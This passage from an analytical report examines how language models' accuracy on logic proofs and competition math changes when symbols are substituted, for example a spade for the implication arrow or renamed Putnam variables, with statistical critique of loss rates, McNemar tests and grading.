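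The benchmark contains 9,095 problems of six kinds: basic arithmetic; arithmetic in bases 3 to 5; word problems; guessing a function from its values; operations on bits, strings, lists and sets; and the same operations with new symbols. Δ compares the last two kinds. The study covered 19 models, including 14 open models with 7 to 72 billion parameters, as well as three systems that organize several calls to a model. The models date from around 2024 and are far weaker than today's.

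Each model answered once directly and once after being told to work step by step. With direct answers, the four models of about 70 billion parameters had an average Δ of 0.10 for new operators, 0.40 for new operands and 0.41 for both. The table shows some individual results alongside the original accuracy.

| Model and prompt | Original accuracy | Δ, new operators | Δ, new operands | Δ, both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
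| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, step by step | 0.11 | 0.04 | 0.06 | 0.08 |
| QwQ-32B, direct | 0.33 | 0.02 | 0.23 | 0.21 |
| QwQ-32B, step by step | 0.83 | 0.31 | 0.50 | 0.58 |
| Llama-3.3-70B, direct | 0.44 | 0.11 | 0.42 | 0.43 |
| Llama-3.3-70B, step by step | 0.69 | 0.17 | 0.37 | 0.43 |
| DeepSeek V3, direct | 0.67 | 0.08 | 0.37 | 0.41 |

Ma and colleagues conclude that models depend more on familiar operands than on familiar operators. That is probably true of some tasks, but part of the difference may come from the problems. The tasks with new operands include sorting lists and finding the largest number. If random letters replace the ten digits, nobody can sort a list without learning the order of the letters, and a few solved examples may not reveal it. An error on such a problem says little about memory. (A proof in propositional calculus avoids this, because its variables have no order.)

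They also observe that Δ sometimes rises when a model works step by step, and suggest that doing so may strengthen its dependence on particular tokens. The original accuracies point to a simpler explanation. For QwQ-32B, Δ rose from 0.21 to 0.58, but subtracting Δ from the original accuracy gives about 0.12 before and 0.25 after. The model got better with the new symbols too. It just improved more with the old ones. Llama-3.3-70B had the same Δ of 0.43 with both prompts, while its accuracy with new symbols went from about 0.01 to 0.26. (These subtractions are approximate, because the original accuracies include some square-root and date problems that had no replaced version.)

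Δ is hard to interpret without Γ. Ma and colleagues propose combining them into one score, w₁Γ + w₂(1 − Δ), with weights w₁ + w₂ = 1, but this doesn't solve the problem. With equal weights, Γ cancels and the formula becomes (1 + Γ_M)/2, so a model that gets every problem wrong in both versions scores 0.5. Reporting Γ and Γ_M side by side is clearer.

### Which theorems were lost

Two percentages also leave out whether the model solved the same theorems in both versions. Suppose an experimenter gives a model 100 theorems in each version, with these invented results:

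| | Solved in substituted version | Missed in substituted version |
|---|---|---|
| **Solved in original version** | 60 | 20 |
| **Missed in original version** | 5 | 15 |

Accuracy falls from 80% to 65%, so Δ is 0.15. But the model lost 20 theorems, not 15, and gained 5 others. Hao and colleagues measure the losses with a loss rate,

L = b/(b + s),

where b is the number of problems solved only in the original version and s is the number solved in both. Here L is 20/(20 + 60), or 25%. In other words, the model failed on a quarter of the theorems that it had shown it could prove.

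To see whether the drop could be chance, the experimenter can use the exact McNemar test. The 75 theorems with the same result in both versions don't favour either one, so the test ignores them. If the new symbols had no effect, each of the other 25 theorems would be equally likely to be a loss or a gain, like 25 tosses of a fair coin. The probability of a split at least as uneven as 20 to 5, in either direction, is

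p = 2 × [C(25,0) + C(25,1) + … + C(25,5)] / 2²⁵ = 2 × 68,406 / 33,554,432 ≈ 0.004,

where C(25,k) is the number of ways to choose k theorems from 25. So chance is an unlikely explanation. Hao and colleagues ran the same test on real results for DeepSeek-V4-Pro, using problems whose mathematical setting they had changed along with the answer, which goes further than symbol substitution. The model lost 24 problems and gained 6, giving a p of 0.0014.

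The same two accuracies can come from a different pattern of results. If the model had solved 45 theorems in both versions, 35 only in the original and 20 only in the substituted version, accuracy would still have fallen from 80% to 65%, but L would be 44% and p about 0.06. With so many theorems solved only after the substitution, the model's results look erratic, and the evidence that the symbols caused the drop is weaker.

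Using pairs also makes the estimate of Δ more precise. In the first example, the standard error, which measures how much Δ would typically vary by chance, is √(b + c − (b − c)²/N)/N, where c is the number of gains and N the number of theorems. It is 4.8 percentage points, so a 95% interval for the drop runs from about 6 to 24 points. With a different set of 100 theorems for each version, the standard error would be 6.2 points. Even with pairs, 100 theorems are too few to measure a small drop precisely.

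### Low and high starting scores

Δ cannot exceed a model's accuracy in standard notation. If a model proves 8 of 100 theorems in standard notation, its Δ is at most 0.08, even if it proves none with the new symbols. In Ma and colleagues' study, Δ was 0.08 for Qwen2.5-Math-7B and 0.58 for QwQ-32B when both worked step by step. But Qwen2.5-Math-7B started from an accuracy of 0.11 and QwQ-32B from 0.83, so each lost about 70% of its original accuracy. The smaller Δ therefore doesn't mean that Qwen2.5-Math-7B coped better with the new symbols.

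L avoids this problem because it excludes theorems the model missed in their original version. Hao and colleagues give this as their reason for using it. But L becomes unreliable when few theorems remain. If the model solved only 8 originals, each of those theorems changes L by 12.5 percentage points.

A near-perfect score can hide an effect as well. Suppose all the theorems are equally hard and the new symbols cut a model's odds of proving each one to a third. A model that solved 50% would fall to 25%. A model that solved 98%, which is odds of 49 to 1, would fall only to about 94%, and one that solved 2% would fall to about 0.7%. The odds fall by the same factor in all three cases, but only the first drop would stand out in a test of 100 theorems. L would also be small for the model that started at 98%, because it would still prove most of the theorems.

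Which theorems are too easy depends on the model. On ProofGrid's 400 problems, models' scores under the lenient checker ranged from 15% to 99%, so the same set could show a clear drop in one model and barely any in another. Harder theorems help reveal a drop in strong models. OpenAI's o3 solved 80% of these problems under the lenient checker but 22% of a harder set in the same benchmark.

An experimenter can also count errors within the proofs. GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 had almost the same lenient scores, 97% and 98%, but the checker made 287 repairs to GPT-5.1's proofs and 79 to GPT-5.2's. A count like this could reveal whether emoji cause more small errors without making the proofs fail.

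### Run-to-run variation

Language models usually pick each token partly at random, so the same model can prove a theorem on one attempt and fail on the next. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, separates this prediction noise from data noise, which comes from the choice of test questions. The variance of a score is the sum of the two. Wang compared many pairs of models on the same questions and found that prediction noise was usually the larger part. An experimenter can reduce it by running each question several times and averaging the results.

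Pairing the results and averaging over several runs can make much smaller differences detectable. On HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, Wang estimates that two models scoring around 50% must differ by 11 percentage points for a significant result if the analysis ignores the pairing and uses one run. Pairing lowers this to 8 points, and pairing with averaging lowers it to between 2 and 4. The same reasoning applies to a substitution test, which compares one model on two versions instead of two models on one version.

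Hao and colleagues ran DeepSeek-V4-Flash three times on the same 87 problems, again comparing the originals with versions that had a new setting and answer. The drops were 26, 22 and 20 points. Each was clearly significant, but a single run would have made the size of the drop seem more exact than it was.

L is especially sensitive to this variation. A model with an 80% chance of proving any theorem, whatever the symbols, would on average solve 64 out of 100 theorems in both versions, 16 only in the original, 16 only in the substituted version and 4 in neither. Δ would be zero, but L would be 16/80, or 20%, because L includes only the theorems that the model solved in the original version, some of them by luck, and counts every failure in the substituted version as a loss.

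This may explain an odd result in Hao and colleagues' study, where replacing variables with helpful names such as "radius" gave an L of about 30% but barely changed accuracy. Their main experiment ran each version only once, so it can't separate the effect of the names from ordinary variation.

The remedy is to run the original version twice and calculate L between the two runs. In the invented example, the model solved 80 originals and then missed 20 of them in the new symbols. If it also missed 10 of the 80 on a second run of the originals, L between the two runs would be 12.5%, and half of the apparent loss would be ordinary variation.

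When there is no second run, one can use the gains to make a rougher correction. If the symbols make no difference, gains and losses should be equal on average, so one can subtract the 5 gains from the 20 losses and divide by 80. This gives about 19%, which is Δ/Γ, the accuracy drop as a share of the original accuracy.

With more runs of each theorem, the experimenter can see which theorems the new symbols affect. If the model proves a theorem in 9 of 10 original runs but only 2 of 10 substituted runs, the new symbols almost certainly made it harder, while a drop from 6 to 5 is little evidence of an effect. A McNemar test shouldn't count the runs as separate theorems, because ten attempts at each of 100 theorems still cover only 100 theorems. The test should instead use each theorem's average in the two versions.

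## What happened when the implication arrow was replaced by a spade?

Most of the five models that Dias-Alexiou and colleagues tested wrote worse proofs when a spade replaced the implication arrow. The best model, Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus, got 66.67% of the steps right with the arrow and 33.33% with the spade when the prompt listed all 14 axioms. When the prompt listed only the axioms that the proof needs, its score fell from 86.67% to 72.00%. The other four models got so few steps right with the arrow that most of their scores could not fall much. All five date from 2024 or earlier, so their scores are now mainly of historical interest.

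### Two theorems and two lists of axioms

The researchers took two theorems from Dino Rossegger's introduction to mathematical logic. One is the chaining theorem, (P → R) from (P → Q) and (Q → R), whose seven-line proof appears at the start of this report. The other is ((¬P ∨ Q) → (P → Q)): if P is false or Q is true, then P implies Q. Its proof has no hypotheses and uses three axioms:

- Axiom 6: ((φ → χ) → ((ψ → χ) → ((φ ∨ ψ) → χ)))
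- Axiom 7: (φ → (ψ → φ))
- Axiom 10: (¬φ → (φ → ψ))

Here is the reference proof in both notations:

| Line | Original version | Substituted version | Justification |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | ((¬P → (P → Q)) → ((Q → (P → Q)) → ((¬P ∨ Q) → (P → Q)))) | ((¬P ♠ (P ♠ Q)) ♠ ((Q ♠ (P ♠ Q)) ♠ ((¬P ∨ Q) ♠ (P ♠ Q)))) | Axiom 6 |
| 2 | (¬P → (P → Q)) | (¬P ♠ (P ♠ Q)) | Axiom 10 |
| 3 | ((Q → (P → Q)) → ((¬P ∨ Q) → (P → Q))) | ((Q ♠ (P ♠ Q)) ♠ ((¬P ∨ Q) ♠ (P ♠ Q))) | modus ponens, lines 1 and 2 |
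| 4 | (Q → (P → Q)) | (Q ♠ (P ♠ Q)) | Axiom 7 |
| 5 | ((¬P ∨ Q) → (P → Q)) | ((¬P ∨ Q) ♠ (P ♠ Q)) | modus ponens, lines 3 and 4 |

Axiom 6 allows argument by cases. If φ leads to χ, and ψ leads to χ, then (φ ∨ ψ) leads to χ. Here the cases are ¬P and Q, and χ is (P → Q). Line 2 covers the first case and line 4 the second. Modus ponens removes these two conditions from line 1 one at a time, leaving the theorem.

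The researchers wanted a symbol unrelated to implication, and they used the raw Unicode character so that the model's input tokens would be very different from the usual ones.

Each theorem came with either all 14 axioms, to imitate a system that has looked up useful and useless material together, or only the axioms used in the reference proof, renumbered from 1. The shorter list contained what were axioms 6, 7 and 10 in the full list for the theorem above, and axioms 7 and 8 for the chaining theorem. Both lists included modus ponens.

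Besides Claude 3 Opus, the researchers tested OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo and three smaller models with openly available weights: Meta's Llama 3 and Llama 3.1, with 8 billion parameters each, and Google's Gemma 2, with 9 billion. To fit the small models into memory, they compressed the parameters to 4 bits each, which can reduce accuracy somewhat. Two theorems, two lists and two symbols made eight prompts. The researchers collected three answers to each prompt, or 24 per model and 120 in total. Each score below averages about six answers, three for each theorem.

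### Five scores

One of the authors, who has a master's degree in mathematics, graded the answers against the reference proofs. The paper reports five scores:

- **Compliance** is the share of answers that contain a proof and use no hypothesis, axiom or rule from outside the prompt.
- **Extensiveness** is the share of the reference proof's steps that appear in the answer.
- **Correctness** is the share of steps that the model applied properly, with the right substitution into an axiom or a valid use of modus ponens.
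- **Flow** is the share of steps that help to reach the theorem, even if the model did not deduce them validly.
- **Clarity** is a rating of the whole text from 0 ("very incoherent") to 4 ("very coherent").

An accuracy drop would normally compare the share of proofs that are valid from start to finish. None of these metrics measures that, but Correctness, which grades individual steps, comes closest. Both reference proofs have five lines that are not hypotheses, so six answers have 30 steps to grade. Claude's 66.67% is therefore 20 of 30 steps, and its 33.33% is 10. The 72.00% must be 18 of 25, because the paper's other figures imply that this score is based on five answers instead of six.

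A model can score on extensiveness by copying from the question, which contains the theorem and, for the chaining theorem, both hypotheses. A model that did only this could score 3 steps out of 7 for the chaining theorem and 1 out of 5 for the other, an average of 31%. With the full list and the spade, GPT-3.5 scored 30%, Llama 3.1 24% and Llama 3 22%, all less than copying could achieve.

The table gives all five scores, rounded, with the arrow first and the spade second.

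| Model | Axioms | Compliance (%) | Extensiveness (%) | Correctness (%) | Flow (%) | Clarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Opus | needed | 100 / 100 | 95 / 93 | 87 / 72 | 93 / 84 | 3.8 / 3.4 |
| Claude 3 Opus | all 14 | 100 / 83 | 86 / 76 | 67 / 33 | 80 / 50 | 3.7 / 3.0 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | needed | 67 / 83 | 62 / 50 | 30 / 7 | 33 / 20 | 2.7 / 2.3 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | all 14 | 50 / 100 | 36 / 30 | 10 / 7 | 27 / 17 | 3.0 / 2.6 |
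| Llama 3 | needed | 50 / 67 | 50 / 41 | 3 / 3 | 17 / 7 | 1.8 / 1.8 |
| Llama 3 | all 14 | 33 / 83 | 36 / 22 | 10 / 3 | 13 / 0 | 2.2 / 1.6 |
| Llama 3.1 | needed | 33 / 100 | 42 / 41 | 0 / 3 | 7 / 7 | 1.2 / 1.2 |
| Llama 3.1 | all 14 | 67 / 50 | 32 / 24 | 3 / 0 | 7 / 7 | 2.0 / 1.5 |
| Gemma 2 | needed | 0 / 0 | 12 / 0 | 0 / 0 | 3 / 0 | 4.0 / – |
| Gemma 2 | all 14 | 0 / 0 | 17 / 0 | 0 / 0 | 3 / 0 | 4.0 / – |

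Correctness fell in six of the ten rows, stayed level in three and rose in one. But a single step is worth more than 3 percentage points, and correctness fell by more than two steps in only three rows. These were the two rows for Claude and the row for GPT-3.5 with the needed axioms. In that GPT-3.5 row, the number of correct steps fell from 9 to 2 out of 30.

The paper's abstract reports lower-quality proofs from nearly all the models, "in particular open-weights models". The small models wrote much worse proofs than Claude with both the spade and the arrow, and none ever got more than 3 steps out of 30 right. Their results can't show how much they depended on the arrow, because they could barely do the task with it.

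Gemma 2 mostly gave no proof, and the researchers draw no conclusion about its abilities. Its few attempts with the arrow got the top Clarity score but contained no correct steps, so a high Clarity score doesn't imply a valid proof.

### Two changes at once

The largest drop the paper highlights for Claude is in Correctness, from 86.67% with the arrow and only the needed axioms to 33.33% with the spade and all 14 axioms. This comparison changes both the symbol and the list of axioms.

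The four scores in between allow a rough division of the 53-point drop from the easiest prompt to the hardest. If the list is lengthened first, the score falls by 20 points, and adding the spade lowers it by another 33. If the spade is added first, the score falls by 15 points, and lengthening the list lowers it by another 39. The spade therefore accounts for between 15 and 33 points, depending on the order. A second table in the paper separates the two changes and shows an average drop of about 26 points for the spade and 30 for the longer list.

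Claude seems to have coped fairly well with either the spade or the full list of 14 axioms, but badly with both together. This would make sense if the familiar arrow helped it to pick the right axioms from the list, as well as to fill them in. When Claude was given all 14 axioms, half of its answers with the spade used an axiom that the reference proof doesn't need, while none of its answers with the arrow did.

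### Most of the fall comes from one theorem

The November paper does not give separate scores for the two theorems, but readers can work them out with the help of an earlier version, which Dias-Alexiou and colleagues presented in March 2025 at the annual meeting of Japan's Association for Natural Language Processing. The March version has the same models, theorems and symbol, and identical scores for Extensiveness and Clarity, so both papers probably use the same grades. But its Correctness scores are lower. With all 14 axioms, Claude's score fell from 60.95% to 27.62% in the March version and from 66.67% to 33.33% in the November paper.

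The difference fits a change in how the authors treated hypotheses. The chaining theorem has two, which a model only has to copy. Suppose the March version counted them among the steps but never marked them correct, while the November version left them out. Let *a* be the number of correct steps in Claude's three proofs of ((¬P ∨ Q) → (P → Q)), and *b* the number in its three proofs of the chaining theorem. Each is at most 15. The November score is then

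(a + b)/30,

and the March score, with 21 lines in the three chaining proofs, is

½(a/15 + b/21).

For the arrow, the first formula must give 0.6667 and the second 0.6095, so *a* is 14 and *b* is 6. For the spade, they must give 0.3333 and 0.2762, so *a* is 4 and *b* is still 6. The same method works for the short list of axioms, where the paper's breakdown by type of step shows which theorem has the missing answer. The whole numbers below fit that breakdown and both versions of the paper.

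| Theorem | Axioms | Correct steps with → | Correct steps with ♠ |
|---|---|---|---|
| ((¬P ∨ Q) → (P → Q)) | needed | 15 of 15 | 8 of 10 |
| ((¬P ∨ Q) → (P → Q)) | all 14 | 14 of 15 | 4 of 15 |
| Chaining theorem | needed | 11 of 15 | 10 of 15 |
| Chaining theorem | all 14 | 6 of 15 | 6 of 15 |

If this reconstruction is right, one theorem accounts for the entire halving of Claude's score with all 14 axioms. With the arrow, at least two of Claude's three proofs of that theorem were fully correct, since only one step in 15 was wrong. With the spade, none was correct, since even one correct proof would have contributed five correct steps.

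Claude already couldn't prove the chaining theorem with the arrow when it had to choose the axioms itself from the full list, so switching to the spade could hardly have made its results worse. The breakdown by type of step implies that the annotator accepted none of Claude's axiom steps in this proof in either notation, and accepted the same number of uses of modus ponens in both.

A fall from 14 steps to 4 is still large. But it comes from comparing three answers with three others, and the steps within an answer depend on one another. If a model gets line 1 of the proof above wrong, line 3 no longer follows from it, and then neither does line 5, so one bad substitution can make three steps wrong. The spade probably made this theorem harder for Claude 3 Opus, but we can't tell from this study how large the effect would be on other theorems.

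### What went wrong in the proofs

The annotator attached 304 comments to highlighted passages, 170 of them distinct. More than 99% pointed out mistakes. The researchers used a small language model to convert each comment into a list of numbers, with similar wording giving similar numbers, and then used an algorithm to divide the comments into seven groups. They describe four of the groups: failure to recognize the spade as the replacement for the arrow, steps that don't follow from the axiom cited, faulty substitutions, and misuse of modus ponens. They don't report how many comments fell into each group, so we don't know how common each mistake was relative to the others.

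The proof above can illustrate the last three. (The examples that follow are invented.) A faulty substitution into axiom 6 might put ¬P in the φ slot at the start of the line and P in the φ slot near the end:

((¬P ♠ (P ♠ Q)) ♠ ((Q ♠ (P ♠ Q)) ♠ ((P ∨ Q) ♠ (P ♠ Q))))

This mistake is easy to miss because only one ¬ is missing. But the rest of the proof would then lead to ((P ∨ Q) ♠ (P ♠ Q)), which is false when P is true and Q is false. A model would misuse modus ponens if it concluded (P ♠ Q) from (Q ♠ (P ♠ Q)) without having proved Q. A model that wrote line 3 but cited axiom 6 for it would have the right formula with the wrong justification.

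Claude did worse on both axiom steps and modus ponens steps with the spade. With all 14 axioms, its Correctness fell from 44% to 17% on axiom steps and from 83% to 42% on modus ponens. With only the needed axioms, it fell from 92% to 73% on axiom steps and from 83% to 70% on modus ponens. The two Llama models never used modus ponens correctly with either symbol in any condition, although they sometimes cited it for lines that belong in the proof.

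Flow was generally higher than Correctness, which means models often wrote a useful line without a valid reason for it. The researchers take this as a sign that models recall parts of the right answer even when they can't follow the logical steps that lead there. The paper says Flow was always higher, but in its own table both scores are zero for Gemma with the spade, and Llama 3 with the spade and all 14 axioms has 3% for Correctness and 0% for Flow.

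Claude's results on ((¬P ∨ Q) → (P → Q)) with all 14 axioms fit this reading. By the same arithmetic, applied to Extensiveness, all 15 reference steps appeared in its arrow proofs and 12 of the 15 in its spade proofs, though only 4 of those 12 were correct. So with the spade, Claude mostly kept the outline of the proof but carried out most of the steps incorrectly. The drop is therefore unlikely to have come mainly from Claude choosing a different valid proof, which would have lost points in a comparison with a single reference.

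But a model can write useful lines without valid reasons, and so score higher on Flow than on Correctness, without recalling a textbook proof. The last line of every proof is the theorem, which the model can copy from the question. It can also find line 3 by working backwards from the theorem, or write line 3 correctly even though an error in line 1 has left it unsupported. The gap between the two scores also appears with the arrow, so it is weak evidence about the effect of the spade.

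Mistakes also tended to come early. The researchers estimate where the first mistake occurs from where the annotator's highlights begin. On average, this was 14% of the way through Claude's answers, 16% through GPT-3.5's, 18% through Llama 3's and 34% through Llama 3.1's, though Llama 3.1's answers varied enormously in length. An early first mistake is not very surprising in the proof above, because line 1 is by far the hardest to write. It has eight implication signs, and the model has to fill three slots consistently. The figures also combine arrow and spade answers, so we can't tell from them whether the spade made the first mistake come sooner.

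All the models wrote far more than they needed to. The reference proofs are 478 and 452 characters long. Claude's answers averaged about 1,600 characters, and Llama 3.1's about 3,700.

### Why compliance rose

Compliance was the only score that often improved with the spade. It rose in five of the ten rows, fell in two and stayed the same in three. The oddest case was Llama 3.1 with the needed axioms. It kept to the supplied rules in a third of its answers with the arrow and in all of them with the spade, but got at most one step in 30 right with either symbol.

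The researchers suggest that the spade made recall harder. A prompt with the arrow looks like many texts in the training data, and the model brings in material from them that the prompt doesn't allow. Formulas with spades resemble those texts less, so the model recalls less of this material. GPT-3.5's answers support this explanation. With the spade, none of them used a rule of inference from outside the prompt. With the arrow, a third did when the model had the needed axioms, and half did when it had all 14.

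The paper doesn't name the rules a model might bring in, but they are easy to guess. Many logic courses teach a rule that goes directly from (P → Q) and (Q → R) to (P → R), which would prove the chaining theorem in one step. A model might also make a temporary assumption, as in natural deduction, which would count as an extra hypothesis. Both moves are valid logic, but this exercise doesn't allow them. A model that has read about them will have seen them written with an arrow, or perhaps a ⊃, rather than a spade.

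Another, less interesting explanation is that the models took fewer steps and so had fewer chances to break a rule. The researchers observe that the spade seemed to reduce steps of every type, including useful ones, in the answers of GPT-3.5 and the Llama models.

Higher compliance did not mean that a model understood the rules better. An answer complies if it uses only what the prompt supplies, even if it picks the wrong axioms and fills them in incorrectly. When the prompt supplied all 14 axioms and used the spade, all of GPT-3.5's answers complied, but each used an axiom that the reference proof doesn't need.

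The size of the rise is uncertain too. The paper's text puts average compliance at 43.85% with the arrow and 71.89% with the spade, a gap of 28 points. The simple means of the ten scores in its main table are 50.0% and 66.7%, a gap of 17 points. The text also puts compliance slightly higher with the full list of axioms than with the other list (63.39% against 60.22%), while the table puts it slightly lower (56.7% against 60.0%). Perhaps the authors weighted the answers in some way they don't describe. Compliance was higher with the spade in both calculations.

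The March version couldn't have shown this effect, because it counted any answer containing a proof as compliant. By that measure, Claude, GPT-3.5 and Llama 3.1 scored 100% throughout. Llama 3 fell from 100% with the arrow to 83% with the spade. Gemma 2 gave a proof in 5 of its 12 answers with the arrow and in none with the spade, which could mean that the strange symbol stopped it from attempting a proof.

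### How far to trust the grades

The annotator saw the prompt with each answer, and so knew which symbol the model had been given. Nobody else graded the same answers, so it is impossible to tell how many grades a second mathematician would have changed. The authors acknowledge that such human judgments are subjective and hope to use several annotators in future. Checking a substitution is fairly mechanical, but judging clarity or whether a line "contributes" to a proof is a matter of opinion.

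The authors defend using only one reference proof per theorem because a comparison needs a fixed baseline. They add that Correctness and Flow fall as Clarity falls, so the reference seems to track the real quality of the answers. This holds for Claude, whose answers had 66% of steps correct in the top band for clarity and 20% in the next. It doesn't hold for GPT-3.5, whose least clear answers had 60% of steps correct and whose clearest had 16%. The same person also gave both grades, so agreement between them is weaker support than it would be with two graders.

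A bigger gap in the design is that it has no control symbol, such as ⊃, to help separate the effect of losing the arrow from the effect of the spade itself.

### Later work

Nobody appears to have published a repeat of the spade experiment on newer models or with a full set of emoji. The same group, Dias-Alexiou, Marrese-Taylor and colleagues, followed up on the grading instead in *Replacing the Human in the Loop*. They put the annotator's questions to language models, including reasoning models, and compared the models' grades with the human ones. They found that the models still had important limitations as graders.

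Abi Akl, Gandon and colleagues (2026), in *Are you Talking Logic to Me?*, also replaced logical operators, but in a different task, where models read some premises and judged whether a conclusion was true, false or unknown. One notation uses ":-" for →, "&" for ∧ and "all" for ∀ ("for all"), and omits the sign for "there exists". Each prompt included the grammar of its notation.

The new notation made no consistent difference for Gemma 2 with 2 billion parameters. On a set of 301 problems, its F1 score, a measure of classification accuracy that runs from 0 to 1, was 0.302 with the standard symbols and 0.295 with the replacements. On a set of 1,204, the scores were 0.210 and 0.193. When the prompt also explained what type of argument the problem contained and gave an example, the model scored higher with the standard symbols on the smaller set (0.400 against 0.364) but lower on the larger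 one (0.137 against 0.258). These scores are close to what guessing among the three possible labels would achieve, which is also a weakness of the small models' spade results.

Repeating the test with stronger models would require harder theorems than these two. ProofGrid, by Arkoudas and Batzoglou, includes 200 suitable problems in standard notation, set in a Hilbert system with only three axioms, two of which are axioms 7 and 8 here. Under the lenient checker, Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 71% of them, GPT-5.2 39%, Claude Opus 4.5 14% and GPT-4o 2%.

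In proofs written entirely in familiar notation, the models' errors included false instances of axioms and misapplied modus ponens, much as in the spade study. When the strongest models misapplied modus ponens, they had usually combined (p ⇒ q) with some formula other than p. To show that the spade causes such mistakes, an experimenter would therefore have to show that they are more common with the spade than with the arrow.

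## Do larger tests with renamed variables and theorems show the same loss?

In larger tests, renaming has usually lowered models' accuracy less than the spade lowered Claude 3 Opus's. Hao and colleagues renamed the variables in 1,051 competition problems, and the average accuracy of 18 models fell by 1 to 3 percentage points, depending on the kind of name. Li scrambled the names in 68 Lean exercises and found that accuracy fell significantly in two of five models.

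Both tests used strings of characters as replacements instead of emoji. Hao and colleagues didn't change any operators or constants such as π and e, so their test resembles replacing P with a frog emoji while keeping the arrow. Li also renamed operators but kept Lean's own commands.

### The buoy problem

Hao and colleagues built their collection, PutnamGAP, from all 1,051 problems posed between 1938 and 2024 in the William Lowell Putnam competition, a famously hard contest for undergraduates in the United States and Canada. Of these, 803 ask for a proof and 248 for a calculation. OpenAI's o3 suggested new names for the variables and parameters, and a program then replaced the old names, rejecting any new name that the problem already used.

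One problem from 1938 concerns a buoy made of a cylinder and two equal cones, all of the same height. For a given surface area, what shape has the greatest volume? The reference solution calls the radius r, the height h, the volume V and the surface area S. It finds that V = (5/3)πr²h and that the best shape has h/r = 2√5/5, or about 0.89. These are the four sets of new names:

| Version | r | h | V | S |
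|---|---|---|---|---|
| Descriptive | radius | altitude | volume | surfacearea |
| Unrelated | monument | daybreak | calendar | landscape |
| Misleading | perimeterlength | depthvalue | surfacearea | corevolume |
| Garbled | qzxwvtnp | yrklsfhd | mnbvcxza | asdfghjk |

The misleading version calls the volume "surfacearea" and the surface area "corevolume". But the models never saw these names, because the buoy question is written entirely in words and the letters appear only in the reference solution. The original question and all four renamed versions are therefore identical. If a model solves one and misses another, the cause must be chance or the grading. A grader may find it harder to compare an answer that uses r and h with a reference solution full of garbled strings. The paper doesn't report how many of the 1,051 questions contain no symbols to rename.

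Each problem also has a fifth version, which keeps the plan of the proof but changes the setting. The new buoy has only one cone, half as tall as the cylinder, and its flat bottom counts towards the surface area. The steps are the same as before: write the area and volume in terms of r and h, use the fixed area to eliminate one of them, differentiate, check the endpoints and convert the result into a ratio. With k for h/r, the answer is now the positive solution of

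15k³ − 32k² + 96k − 128 = 0,

which is about 1.552. This isn't symbol substitution, because the answer changes. It is also a harder problem. In the original, setting the derivative to zero gives r⁴ = S²/(20π²) at once, while the new version leads to a cubic equation with no neat solution.

### Results for 18 models

Each model answered each version once, and another language model graded the answers. The table shows the percentage correct for seven of the models and the average for all 18.

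| Model | Original | Descriptive | Unrelated | Misleading | Garbled | Changed setting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 78.4 | 75.2 | 74.3 | 72.8 | 72.9 | 63.5 |
| Grok 4 | 60.1 | 59.0 | 56.6 | 55.9 | 55.2 | 45.5 |
| o3 | 51.5 | 52.8 | 47.6 | 49.5 | 46.8 | 38.6 |
| o4-mini | 41.5 | 43.0 | 38.3 | 38.5 | 40.4 | 29.1 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 26.5 | 23.0 | 22.2 | 21.7 | 21.4 | 13.8 |
| GPT-4.1 | 24.9 | 23.4 | 21.2 | 22.0 | 22.6 | 14.8 |
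| GPT-4o | 6.5 | 6.3 | 5.3 | 4.7 | 4.7 | 3.0 |
| Average of 18 | 28.3 | 27.5 | 25.6 | 25.4 | 25.1 | 18.3 |

Descriptive names made almost no difference on average, and the other three kinds of renaming each lowered scores by about 3 points. The paper's text reports median drops of 2.1 points for the most harmful renaming and 10.3 for the changed setting, but the medians calculated from its table are about 3 and 12.

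The drops are small but consistent. With unrelated, misleading or garbled names, accuracy fell in 53 of the 54 combinations of model and kind of name. The exception was Mistral's model, which gained 0.1 points with unrelated names. The 54 results aren't independent, because all the models answered the same problems, but chance alone seems unlikely to produce this pattern. If many questions had no symbols to rename, the drop on the remaining questions was probably larger than the average.

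A low starting score also limits how far accuracy can fall. GPT-4.1 nano solved only 8.8% of the original Putnam problems, and garbled names lowered its score by 2.2 points. On 159 easier problems from another collection, MATH, the same kind of renaming lowered its score by 21.4 points.

About half of the Putnam problems, 518, were already in Putnam-AXIOM, an earlier machine-readable dataset. The four renamings lowered accuracy by an average of 2.7 points on these and 1.8 on the other 533. We would expect a larger drop on the first group if models had memorized the more accessible problems. But the paper doesn't give the original accuracy for each group, and if the first group is also easier, models had more accuracy to lose there.

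The changed setting lowered accuracy by 10 points on average, and o3 fell from 51.5% to 38.6%. Hao and colleagues conclude that strong models' main remaining weakness is carrying a plan into a new setting. But the changed versions are often harder. The researchers had DeepSeek-V4-Flash compare the two versions of every problem, without telling it which was the original. It rated 487 of the changed versions harder, 27 easier and 537 about the same. On those 537, the changed setting lowered average accuracy by 3.4 points, compared with at most 2.0 for any of the renamings. Harder problems therefore seem to explain most, but not all, of the 10-point drop.

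### Why so many solved problems were lost

The loss rates look far worse than the accuracy drops. Hao and colleagues report a median loss rate of 40% for renaming, which means the typical model missed that share of the problems it had solved in the original version. Accuracy fell by only 3 points because models also solved many problems they had originally missed.

The paper gives loss rates for all the models' answers pooled together. These are somewhat lower than the median, because strong models solve more problems and so count for more in the pool. Multiplying them by the average original accuracy of 28.3% gives a rough picture of what happened to every 100 problems:

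| Version | Loss rate | Solved before, now missed | Missed before, now solved | Net drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Descriptive | 30.0% | 8.5 | 7.7 | 0.8 |
| Unrelated | 33.6% | 9.5 | 6.8 | 2.7 |
| Misleading | 35.7% | 10.1 | 7.2 | 2.9 |
| Garbled | 35.7% | 10.1 | 6.9 | 3.2 |
| Changed setting | 57.3% | 16.2 | 6.2 | 10.0 |

Most of the 30% loss with descriptive names is probably ordinary variation between attempts, so we can use that version as a rough substitute for a second run of the originals. Compared with that version, garbled names raise the loss rate by only about 6 percentage points, while the changed setting raises it by 27.

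DeepSeek-V4-Flash's three runs don't provide a better baseline. The model solved 38, 38 and 35 of the 87 originals, but the paper doesn't report how many problems the model solved in one run and missed in another. The model didn't answer the renamed versions in this test either.

In another experiment in the paper, the researchers took 442 cases in which one of four models had solved the original problem but missed the renamed version, and asked the renamed question again. The models solved 108 of them, or 24%, so those problems weren't out of their reach in the new notation.

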